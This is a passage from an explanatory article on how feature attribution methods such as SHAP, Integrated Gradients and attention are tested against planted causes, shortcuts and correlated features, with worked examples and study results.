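DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP that builds on DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in output. ExPerturb searches for a small region that is enough to preserve the output, and IBA restricts the flow of information inside the network to find what is necessary for the prediction. ExPerturb, IBA and Grad-CAM produce smooth maps of positive evidence only, so Zhang and colleagues blurred the key for them.

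Arras and colleagues also found that Integrated Gradients did much worse with a black baseline. In this network, we know that this happened because black was an unfamiliar colour and activated the random channels. People would barely notice the difference between the black baseline, with a value of 0 in all three colour channels, and the true background, with a value of 20 in each.

The same flaw undermines the common practice of judging attributions by changing pixels and measuring how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods against the known answer, then ranked them again with Insertion, a metric that restores pixels to a blank image in order of attribution. The two rankings had almost no correlation (0.02). When they removed the random channels, the correlation rose to only 0.42. For Deletion, which removes pixels instead, it rose from 0.47 to 0.61.

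### How far do hand-built networks resemble trained ones?

The drawback of this certainty is that nobody trained the network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully resemble a trained one, and that they covered only image tasks and no transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They compare one of their networks, which has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, to a small trained image network with 10 layers and 1.2 million weights. Similar size is weak evidence of similar behaviour, though. For example, the colour counter stops counting a pixel if its red value changes from 255 to 254. A network trained on photographs would be unlikely to depend on such a tiny change.

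The choice of hand-built network also affects which methods look good. In a second task, Zhang and colleagues built a network that counts the white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. LRP, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients were almost perfect. IBA, which had ranked second of eight methods at finding the positive pixels in the colour task, beat only the two baselines, a constant map and a random one.

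Zhang and colleagues note that a method that fails on one network can't be faithful on every network of that kind, but that passing proves nothing general. A failure also doesn't show whether the method would fail on networks that people actually train, so they looked at a network trained on ordinary photographs. DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, much as it had in the colour task. This suggests a similar fault, but nobody knows which signs were correct for that network. Networks with hand-set weights seem best for finding faults in a method or its settings, while networks trained with random labels seem best for estimating how it will do on a network that learned from data. Neither replaces a direct check on the trained network, such as the single-feature changes used in the later benchmark SMERF.

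### The same dispute over graph networks

Researchers working on graph neural networks found the same problem independently. These networks take a graph as input, which is a set of connected nodes, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A typical benchmark plants a small pattern, or motif, in a larger random graph, and the motif determines the label. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argue that the motif is often a poor standard for judging attributions.

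*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections. One concerns bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its scores for every input. If motif A marks one class and motif B the other, a network can detect only B and let the constants produce the answer "A" by default. Because the network never uses motif A, no faithful method would highlight A. This is the same problem as the missing watermark. Another objection is that a trivial rule, such as choosing the nearest nodes, may recover the motif without examining the network. And if the network performs poorly, a method may miss the motif because the network never learned it. Faber and colleagues built three new benchmarks to avoid these problems. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) accepts the criticism and introduces its own graph generator for the same purpose.

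In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of graph network on four planted-motif datasets, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. In one dataset, the motif is either a five-node ring or a "house" (a square with a triangular roof). The house has one more connection, so nodes have exactly 2 connections on average in graphs with a ring and 2.08 in graphs with a house. A network can therefore separate the classes perfectly by computing this average, without recognising either shape. The same shortcut works in two of the other datasets.

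Fontanesi and colleagues then scored the attributions against two answer keys, the original motif and the well-connected nodes that raise the average. Chance scores 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1. For one network trained on the ring-and-house data, Integrated Gradients scored 0.78 against the motif and 1.0 against the well-connected nodes. For another network, it scored 1.0 against the motif and 0.41 against the well-connected nodes. A tester with only the motif key would have blamed the attribution method for the first network's 0.78.

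Anyone can verify that the average separates the classes by counting in the graphs. It is less certain which network used which rule, because Fontanesi and colleagues inferred this from the attributions, whose reliability is in doubt. The methods also give conflicting results in places. On a dataset with a planted grid, the Integrated Gradients attributions for the second network pointed to the averaging rule, while those from CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, matched the motif better.

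Their fourth dataset is a control. The label depends on whether a house is green or blue, and the average number of connections ranges from 2.03 to 2.35 in both classes, so the networks can't use it as a shortcut. On this dataset, Integrated Gradients and CAM scored at least 0.94 against the planted motif for all three networks.

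## How well do attribution methods find one planted cause?

When a network can succeed only by using a planted mark, a faithful attribution method should put nearly all of its attribution in the planted region. Zhou and colleagues tested five saliency methods this way in 2021, and none consistently met that standard.

### Marks on photographs of birds

The dataset contains 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, grouped into four pairs that a network often confused. A network trained on all eight species recognised only 40 of 100 fish crows and mistook 37 for common ravens. If a network suddenly scored above 95% on such a pair, it would look superhuman, and its developers would want to know why.

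For each test they trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on photographs of two similar species. They assigned the labels at random, then altered only the photographs labelled positive, using one of five manipulations: blurring everything outside a central circle, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, replacing random pixels in a stripe with noise, or adding a watermark. The watermark was "IMG" followed by four random digits, placed at random inside a fixed rectangle.

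The five methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from 50 copies of the image with random noise added. The version of SHAP was GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients.

SHAP did best on the networks that passed 95% accuracy. When the planted region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its attribution there. A random map would score 40%, and a perfect method would score 100%. The other 31% of SHAP's attribution fell on parts of the photograph that could not explain the network's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues argue that those parts affected at most 5% of the network's answers.

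A share of 69% might still be enough for a developer to notice the mark. On these averages, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside it. But SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of manipulation, and a developer looking for an unknown artefact doesn't know which type to expect.

### Images without the mark

The methods often gave the watermark's rectangle a higher share of the attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The share should be high in both cases, because the network has to check that rectangle to classify either kind of image. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network locates the watermark when there is one and otherwise answers "negative" by default. They add that methods like LIME, which work by altering the input, can easily hide a watermark but can't easily add one.

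In the X-ray example, a saliency map for an unstamped image might not highlight the empty corner, even if the network classified the image as healthy because the stamp was missing. A developer looking for the stamp would do better to examine the images classified as cancer.

Recent work on language models shows a similar gap. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate components. The test uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by a known edit, and measures how well SHAP ranks the components affected by the edit above randomly chosen ones. SHAP's AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 when the edit inserted something but only 0.52 when it removed something. The edits were made to individual texts and no cause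 was planted in the training data, so the result resembles the watermark finding but doesn't replicate it.

### Accuracy and visibility

With random labels, a network starts training at about 50% accuracy and can improve only by relying more on the mark, so the attribution share should rise with accuracy. Zhou and colleagues computed this share at intermediate stages of training and found a consistent rise only for SHAP on watermarks. For other combinations of method and manipulation, the trend was slight or noisy. A developer could not have used the maps from those combinations to distinguish a network that had barely begun to use the mark from one that depended on it.

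They then varied how visible each manipulation was while keeping its region the same size. The watermark's font ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, for example, and the noise replaced between 2% and 10% of the pixels in its stripe. They trained another 100 networks, 20 for each manipulation.

SHAP gave larger watermarks a higher share, and no other combination showed a consistent upward trend. A faithful method would also show a flat trend, because its share would be near 1 at every level of visibility. But none of the methods reliably caught the less visible marks. This is a serious gap because people can often spot obvious artefacts themselves and need attribution methods most for the faint ones. SHAP's good results on large watermarks may also be weak evidence of what the network learned, since Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that five attribution methods highlighted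 a watermark whether or not it had helped predict the label in training.

### Attention on articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text, using 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label. Their network read each review in both directions and used an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and combines the words in proportion to their weights. The weights add up to 1, and many researchers had treated them as attributions.

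The network was more than 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet they received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Even when an article received more attention than its neighbours, words elsewhere in the review often received even more.

One likely reason is that the network mixes information between words before it applies attention. The representation of "beer" in "the beer" may already encode that "the" came before it. The network can then get information about the article from the noun, so a high weight on "beer" doesn't mean that the word itself mattered.

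In a harder version, Zhou and colleagues added look-alike articles that did not predict the label. They split each review in half and let the articles in one half depend on the label as before. In the other half, they chose "a" or "the" at random and changed every article to it. To classify the review, the network had to use the articles in the correct half and ignore the rest. They trained 11 networks for each arrangement, and all were over 97% accurate. The table gives the average attention and standard deviation across the networks.

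| Half that decides the label | Attention on deciding articles | Their share of words | Attention on look-alikes | Their share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.9% ± 25.7% | 4.1% | 5.9% ± 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Second | 12.0% ± 8.4% | 3.8% | 12.6% ± 9.3% | 4.1% |

When the second half decided the label, the look-alikes received slightly more attention than the articles that mattered. The large standard deviation in the first row shows that testing a single network can mislead. The first network trained on that arrangement put its attention exclusively on the deciding articles, as a faithful attribution would, but the pattern did not persist with ten more networks. The study might have reported that attention works if it had tested only the first network.

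### Models that select their own evidence

Rationale models are meant to avoid the problem with attention. A selector picks out some of the words, and a second part of the model classifies the text using only those words, which serve as the explanation. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions, one that trains the selector by reinforcement learning and one that replaces the selector's yes-or-no choices with a continuous approximation so that ordinary gradient training works.

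The models were trained to select between 7% and 15% of the words. Because articles made up 7.9% of the words, a model that selects 7% can find at most about 89% of the articles, and one that selects 15% must fill nearly half of its selection with other words. Both versions came close to these limits, except for the continuous version at the lowest selection rate. It tended to pick the first few words of every review, although it still included some articles.

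Both versions had more difficulty with the look-alikes. They selected almost nothing but articles, but they missed some that decided the label and included some that did not. The errors were worse with reinforcement learning, which is known to be difficult to train. The design guarantees that the classifier sees only the selected words, but the classifier can still ignore some of them. A reader shown a look-alike article could therefore reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had influenced the answer.

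### When the photograph also predicts the label

In the experiments so far, only the planted mark could help predict the label. Zhou and colleagues also trained 120 networks for which the original photograph could help. They raised r, the probability that an image keeps its original label, from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They used two pairs of similar species and two pairs of distinct ones, such as a tern and a crow. All the networks were more than 95% accurate.

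For a perfect network, the Shapley value gives the mark (M) a share of at least 1.5 − r, as before. If the network has accuracy p, and a(O) ≤ r is again the accuracy available from the original image without the mark, the same calculation gives

$$\text{share of } M = \frac{2p-\tfrac12-a(O)}{2p-1} \;\ge\; \frac{2p-r-\tfrac12}{2p-1}$$

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, the bound is 0.67 instead of 0.70, so a few errors make little difference.

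The formula also predicts that the mark's share will differ between the pairs. Distinct species are easier to recognise, so a(O) should be close to r and the share should be low. For a perfect network, the share would be 0.7 if a(O) were 0.8, as it might be for a tern and a crow, and 0.9 if a(O) were 0.6, as it might be for two terns.

Only two methods followed the predicted range, and only for watermarks. SHAP's share fell clearly as r rose. Plain gradients followed the range on images with a watermark, but not on images without one. For the other four manipulations, no method showed the trend, including SHAP, which is designed to approximate Shapley values. The saliency maps also showed no clear difference between similar and distinct species. Zhou and colleagues found it "concerning" that so many maps were inconsistent with widely accepted axioms.

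This is weaker evidence against the methods than the results at r = 0.5. The range comes from the Shapley value of accuracy over a whole dataset, with the image divided into two parts. The methods divide the output for a single image among thousands of pixels, and the test then adds up absolute values. Because of this difference, a method's result could fall outside the range even if the method doesn't misrepresent the network. A result inside the range isn't always strong evidence for a method either, since a random map would satisfy the bound at r = 0.9 and above if the region covered 60% of the image.

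*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a test that needs no Shapley range. The test leaves the labels unchanged and adds a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to anywhere from none to all of the training images. As the block becomes more common, the classifier relies on it more and loses accuracy on images without it. That accuracy directly measures how well the classifier still uses the real content, so a faithful method's attribution to the real content should fall as the accuracy falls. The comparison relies on a correlation across only four planting rates.

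### Rehearsing a method before using it

These results suggest ways to learn more from the dry run that Zhou and colleagues recommend. The planted mark should resemble the artefacts that worry developers, including faint ones, because success with a large watermark did not carry over to other manipulations. Developers should also score images with and without the mark, and train several networks, since a single network can give a misleading result.

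### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The networks in these experiments are old, and newer attribution methods have appeared since. Some results from recent tests are better, but mostly on easier questions, such as whether a method scores a planted name higher than an ordinary one. None of the tests below repeats the random-label experiment, so they don't show whether a newer method would come closer to a share of 1.

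Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Although the names occurred in just 0.3% of the training reviews, the model learned to use them. When the researchers replaced the original actor in positive test reviews with the actor from the negative reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. The model still used the rest of the review as well.

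Their new method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), finds the attention heads (components that move information between words) whose output pushes the model directly towards one label, then traces that push back to individual words. The researchers tested whether each method gave the "bad" actor's name a higher score than a random name in the same review. HTA and LIME both separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. HTA also left a wider gap between their scores, which would make it easier to choose a threshold for flagging suspicious words. HTA needs one pass through the model, while LIME used 3,000.

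HTA had an advantage in this test because Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processed these same names. They say it needs testing on other kinds of planted cause. They also warn that it might highlight a full stop merely because the model has gathered information about the sentence there, much like the problem with attention on the word "beer".

*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) combines attention with gradients and reports that a planted trigger word stands out clearly in BERT, another language model. The result looks much better than that of attention alone on the beer reviews, but the triggers were rare strings such as "cf" and "tq", which stand out far more than "the". A fair comparison would need the same trigger for both methods.

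*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) introduces a method for measuring whether the image or the text determined the answer of a classifier that takes both. A planted marker in the image raised the image's attribution from 39.6% to 74.9%, and a planted line beginning "Site:" raised the text's attribution from 41.2% to 72.9%. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, the method flagged every case with a planted image marker and 73.8% of those with a planted text line. The test pools were small (10 to 15 inputs per group) and included only cases in which the classifier had verifiably followed the marker. The new method was barely better than an existing one, InterSHAP, at detecting the image marker (AUROC 0.987 against 0.985), and the two tied at 1.000 on the text line.

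*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the cause in the training images. It adds a coloured patch to the corner of some dog photographs, so that the network mistakes ships with the patch for dogs. The method then finds the training images most responsible for such a mistake and highlights the pixels in them that contributed. When the patch was more common in the training data, more of the highlighted pixels fell inside it. Most methods failed to show this trend as the bird networks became more accurate, although this experiment changed the training data instead of following one network through training.

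Better scores on ordinary photographs are harder to interpret. Domeniconi and colleagues propose RefineCAM, which multiplies together the saliency maps from several layers of a network to produce a sharper map. They tested it on 1,000 natural photographs with their own metric, which they had checked against the planted shapes. RefineCAM raised the scores of most methods they applied it to, but lowered the score of one, Guided Grad-CAM, on all four networks. They did not report how RefineCAM itself scored against the shapes.

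## Why is a single independent cause an easy case?

The bird photographs were an unusually easy test for attribution methods. Because Zhou and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the mark was the only useful feature, and nothing else in the photographs varied with it. Features of real data are rarely so isolated. A loan applicant's income varies with age and education, and a hospital's timestamp varies with how ill its patients are. When features vary together, sensible definitions of attribution give different answers for the same model, so a tester can't be sure which answer to expect.

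### Two features and one cause

In a simple example, two features, X₁ and X₂, are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The label equals X₁. The model has learned this perfectly, so its output is also X₁, and changing X₂ does not affect it. The input to explain has the values x₁ and x₂.

The gradient is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, whatever the correlation, because it depends only on the model.

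Computing a Shapley value also requires choosing how to fill in missing features. The formula uses v(S), the output when only the features in S are known, but a model can't run with a feature missing, so the software samples values for it and averages the outputs. Independent sampling draws the missing feature from its overall distribution, ignoring the known features. Conditional sampling draws it from its distribution given the known features.

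With nothing known, the average output is 0. With x₁ known, the output is x₁, whether or not x₂ is known too. The Shapley value of X₂ is therefore

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\,[\,v(\{2\}) - 0\,] + \tfrac12\,[\,x_1 - x_1\,] = \tfrac12\, v(\{2\})$$

so the kind of sampling matters only when x₂ is known and x₁ is missing. Under independent sampling, x₂ has no influence on the values drawn for X₁. Their average is 0, and X₂ gets nothing. Under conditional sampling their average is ρx₂, so X₂ gets ρx₂/2. The two Shapley values must add up to the output, which leaves X₁ with x₁ under independent sampling and x₁ − ρx₂/2 under conditional sampling.

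Other measures of importance describe the data rather than the trained model. The simplest is the correlation with the label, which is 1 for X₁ and ρ for X₂. A statistician might instead drop a feature, refit the model, and measure how much less of the label's variance it explains. This decrease is 0 for X₂ and 1 − ρ² for X₁, because the best prediction without X₁ is ρX₂, which explains ρ² of the variance.

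Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that when features are correlated, the right measure of importance depends on its purpose. Measuring how much worse predictions get without a feature suits someone deciding which features to collect, because a feature that others can replace may not be worth collecting. To describe how correlated features share their predictive information, they extend a classical formula that divides the explained variance among features. In this example, the formula gives 1 − ρ²/2 to X₁ and ρ²/2 to X₂.

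The table compares these measures for an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1. Each pair gives the value for X₁ and then for X₂.

| Measure | Formula | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley, independent sampling | x₁ and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley, conditional sampling | x₁ − ρx₂/2 and ρx₂/2 | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Correlation with the label | 1 and ρ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.9 |
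| Variance lost by dropping and refitting | 1 − ρ² and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.19 and 0 |
| Division of explained variance | 1 − ρ²/2 and ρ²/2 | 1 and 0 | 0.595 and 0.405 |

At ρ = 0, every measure assigns all importance to X₁. At ρ = 0.9, the conditional Shapley values of X₁ and X₂ are nearly equal, and dropping X₁ reduces performance by only 0.19, even though the model uses only X₁. The measures differ because they quantify different things, not because of an arithmetic error.

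A test at ρ = 0 therefore can't distinguish these definitions. A method that didn't use the model and just reported each feature's correlation with the label would get a perfect score. It would fail on other data, for example by assigning zero attribution to a suppressor that the model uses.

The same reasoning applies to a timestamp made of many pixels. Suppose the model uses only the stamp, and the stamp is independent of the rest of the image. Knowing a pixel elsewhere then doesn't help predict the stamp, so both kinds of sampling give that pixel zero attribution. They may divide the credit differently among the stamp's pixels, but the stamp's attribution share is 1 either way.

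Independence also makes it easier to check that a model uses the cause. At ρ = 0, a model that ignores X₁ can't explain any of the label's variance. At ρ = 0.9, a model that ignores X₁ and outputs 0.9 times X₂ explains 81% of it, so good performance is much weaker evidence of reliance on X₁. When two features are near-duplicates, which one a trained model relies on can be arbitrary, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once.

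The case is easy only in that everyone agrees on the right answer. Methods can still get it wrong. If the bird networks used only the mark, every definition in the table would assign zero attribution to the rest of the photograph, so disagreement over definitions can't explain the 31% of SHAP's attribution that fell there.

### Independent or conditional sampling?

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for independent sampling. It treats the model's inputs as causes of its output. To measure the effect of one input, we have to set its value and leave the others alone. If we observe that a patient has a high x₁, we also learn something about the patient's x₂, but typing a high x₁ into the computer tells us nothing about x₂. We should therefore sample the missing features from their usual distribution. This argument concerns only how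 the inputs affect the model's output, so it doesn't require knowing how the features influence each other in the world.

The simplest example from Janzing and colleagues has two binary features that are always equal and a model that outputs the first. Conditional sampling gives the unused second feature as much credit as the first. They explain that this is consistent with the Shapley property that a feature that contributes nothing receives no credit, because the property applies to the function v, not to the model. Under conditional sampling, knowing the second feature changes v because it reveals the value of the first.

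Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead ask what output we should expect if we know only some of the features. The conditional average is the best prediction under squared error. On this view, independent sampling is an approximation to this average, and they warn that it can give a completely wrong answer when features are highly dependent.

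Independent sampling also creates unrealistic inputs. At ρ = 0.9, only about 2% of people with x₁ = 1 have a negative x₂, but independent sampling draws a negative x₂ half the time. This is harmless in a model that ignores X₂, but a neural network may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, as the hand-built colour counter did with a black baseline. For example, a model might output X₁ but add 10 whenever the two features differ by more than 3. At ρ = 0.9, real data would almost never trigger the addition, but about 3% of independently drawn pairs would.

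Both groups supported their arguments with experiments in which their preferred method was more accurate, but they defined the true values differently. Aas and colleagues used the conditional values as the true ones and simulated three features with correlations from 0 to 0.98. The standard Kernel SHAP software, which samples independently, was accurate when the features were independent, but all their conditional estimators were more accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models to smartphone movement data and defined the true value as a feature's weight times its distance from the mean. They found that independent sampling was more accurate, but it gives exactly this value for a linear model. These experiments show that the definitions diverge even at low correlations, but they can't establish which one is right.

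Choosing between conditional and independent sampling can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues compared the two on a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. The results were similar for two features that were almost independent of the others, but very different for two that were not. For one customer, the same group of features contributed most towards default under conditional sampling and most against it under independent sampling.

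### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither independent nor conditional sampling is right in general. Independent sampling is "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses, while conditional sampling is "true to the data" because it spreads credit among features that carry the same information.

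Chen and colleagues illustrate the first purpose with loans. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and only features that the bank's model uses can affect its decision. The researchers trained a model to predict default on a public dataset of loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and changed as many as ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the ranking from independent sampling.

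Their other example is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40 at random as the causes, and simulated the drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the true causes than ranking them by Shapley values computed with independent sampling. A biologist who wants candidates for further tests would rather see all the plausible genes than only the ones the Lasso happened to keep.

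The gene experiment plants causes in correlated data, but it defines the correct answer differently from the planted-cause tests in earlier sections. Chen and colleagues scored the rankings by which genes determined the label, whether or not the model used them. If the Lasso gives a causal gene a weight of zero, highlighting that gene is a success in their test but would be an error in a test of faithfulness. When there is a single independent cause and the model is accurate, both tests have the same correct answer.

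They also found that a model could spread credit among correlated features without conditional sampling. Under independent sampling, an Elastic Net, which tends to share weight among such features, recovered more causal genes than the Lasso did. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the calculations for conditional sampling took six hours on a laptop.

Independent sampling seems the better choice for a developer who wants to know whether a network uses a timestamp, because it matches the definition of faithfulness as agreement with the model's reliance. Conditional sampling can still help with a related problem. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Conditional sampling gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with the features in the model. They suggest that this could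 help expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers deliberately left out.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) gives a third answer, which depends on why the features are correlated. Its values match those from independent sampling if a common cause produces the correlation, and the conditional values if the features influence each other. In the two-feature example, X₂ would get a value of zero if a hidden factor drove both features, but ρx₂/2 if X₂ influenced X₁. To use this definition, a developer has to know or assume how the features affect each other in the world, a requirement that Janzing and colleagues wanted to avoid.

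*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial, and it cites Aas and colleagues as a source for the approach they argued against.

Aas and colleagues also suggest summing the values of correlated features and reporting only the total. In the two-feature example, the total is x₁ under both kinds of sampling, so the disagreement disappears. But the total doesn't show which of the two features the model uses, and a developer needs to know that if the group contains a tumour and a timestamp.

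Chen and colleagues call independent features the "best case" for attribution because both approaches then agree. A benchmark with a single independent cause tests methods in that case.

### What a pass or a failure proves

People usually present an attribution method as suitable for a whole class of models, such as all image networks. Zhang and colleagues write this kind of claim as

$$\text{for every } f \in F:\quad M\big(A(f, D),\, f,\, D\big) \ge \gamma$$

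Here A is the attribution method, F is the class of models, and D is the dataset. M measures how faithful the attribution is, and γ is the minimum passing score. A single score below γ refutes the claim, but it takes more than one score above γ to establish it.

In the two-feature example, whether a method passes depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose the pass mark is an attribution share of 0.9 on the feature that the model uses. For the input x₁ = x₂ = 1, conditional Shapley values give X₁ a share of 1 − ρ/2, so they pass up to ρ = 0.2 and fail above it, even though the model stays the same. A claim that a method works in general therefore has to cover different datasets as well as different models, and a pass at ρ = 0 is evidence about only one dataset.

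Repeated passes can show that a method is reliable on similar networks and data. If a method passed on 20 out of 20 separately trained networks, we could be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 14% of networks trained in the same way on the same kind of data. Further passes would lower that figure, but they wouldn't show how the method handles correlated features if none of the training sets had any.

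A developer may need only a method that usually works on their kind of network, so how much a failure matters depends on how closely the test resembles that network and its data. Failing on a single independent cause is serious because it is hard to argue that real data would be easier.

### Are synthetic scores an upper bound?

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, similarly suggest that a method's score on their benchmark, SMERF, is roughly an "optimistic upper bound" on its performance in more complicated real-world cases. SMERF's images are small and black, with some combination of a letter and two white boxes, and a rule ties the label to one or more of these objects.

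Kim and colleagues' results fit this suggestion. When the network relied on one object, most methods put more than half of their attribution on that object on average. Scores fell when the images contained more objects, and fell again when the label depended on several of them. Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. With these backgrounds, every method's share was far below half on the worst group of images, even when only one object mattered.

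Part of that last drop may occur because Integrated Gradients gives no attribution to pixels that match the baseline. With a black baseline, a black background can't receive any attribution, however the network behaves, but a photographic background can wherever its pixels aren't black.

The upper bound is a reasonable expectation, but it would be guaranteed only if the synthetic test were at least as easy as the real case in every way that affects the score. The planted target may be smaller than the real one. A random map's expected share would be only 2.4% on SMERF's larger box, but 30% on a tumour that covered 30% of an X-ray. Visibility also matters, as SHAP gave larger watermarks a higher share in the bird photographs. A test with a faint planted mark could therefore underestimate how well SHAP would find a large hospital stamp.

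Nobody can check the bound directly on natural data, because the true causes there are unknown. The stadium images are closer to natural photographs, but the network still had to detect the same letters and boxes. A low score on an easy synthetic test is a good reason to distrust a method, but a high score doesn't show how much worse the method would do on real data.

### What complete and linear attributions cannot guarantee

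Attribution can be difficult even when features aren't correlated. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a result about complete and linear methods that applies even to models with one feature. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, which can be a single input or a whole dataset. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

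Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent sampling have both properties. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense when features are correlated. The model in the two-feature example has no term in X₂, so a linear method would assign X₂ zero, but conditional Shapley values assign it ρx₂/2.

To see the problem, take one feature that is equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1, and an input of 0.5. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution as the output at 0.5 minus the average output. Here are three possible models:

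| Model | Output at 0.5 | Average output | Attribution | Effect of slightly raising the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| 0 below zero, 1 above | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |
| 0 below zero, 1.5 − x above | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Output falls |

All three models get an attribution of 0.5, so a user can't tell from it whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The attribution depends on the model's average output, which includes its behaviour far from the input. Someone could change that behaviour to produce any attribution they like without altering what the model does near the input.

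Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any number of features. Suppose a user looks at a feature's attribution and decides between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input, such as "flat" and "rising". Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct decision among all models that fit the first description, and the sensitivity the lowest among all that fit the second. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for making the decision,

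$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½ each, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the input and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of models can combine any behaviour near the input with simple bends elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts this reliance on complex models with its own impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

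The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on networks people train, and it is compatible with SHAP's success on large watermarks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at typical cases. For a simple family of one-feature curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

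They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images all the methods performed about as well as guessing. The image test was much harder than finding a watermark because it involved individual pixels rather than a whole region.

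These results matter most when people draw conclusions from a single score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome. The theorem does not support that inference. In the two-feature example, independent sampling gives X₁ an attribution of 0 when x₁ is 0, even though the model's output depends entirely on X₁.

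The gradient measures how the output responds to very small changes in a feature, so it is reliable for those. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and recording the output each time.

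## What happens when several features matter or other objects are in view?

A network trained to detect baseball bats might rely on the bat, or it might ignore the bat and rely on the hitter and the glove, which often appear with it. Kim and colleagues use this example to explain that tests need more than one cause because nobody knows in advance how complicated a network's reasoning is, even when the task looks simple.

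Their benchmark, SMERF, adds two difficulties that the bird photographs avoided. Irrelevant objects may be in view, and several objects may together determine the label. Both can happen without correlation between features. A letter can be in view without helping to predict whether a box is present, and two boxes can together determine a label even if each appears at random.

### SMERF's images and rules

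Each image has a black background of 64 by 64 pixels and up to three white objects at random positions: a letter, a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups of images.

Kim and colleagues wrote seven rules for labelling the groups 0 or 1, and trained a separate network on each. Two of the rules are simple. Under one, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under the other, it is 0 for A and 1 for B. A third rule gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. In the other four, one box acts as a switch that determines which other object matters:

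| Switch | If the switch is present, the label depends on | If it is missing, the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Small box | Large box | Letter |
| Large box | Small box | Letter |
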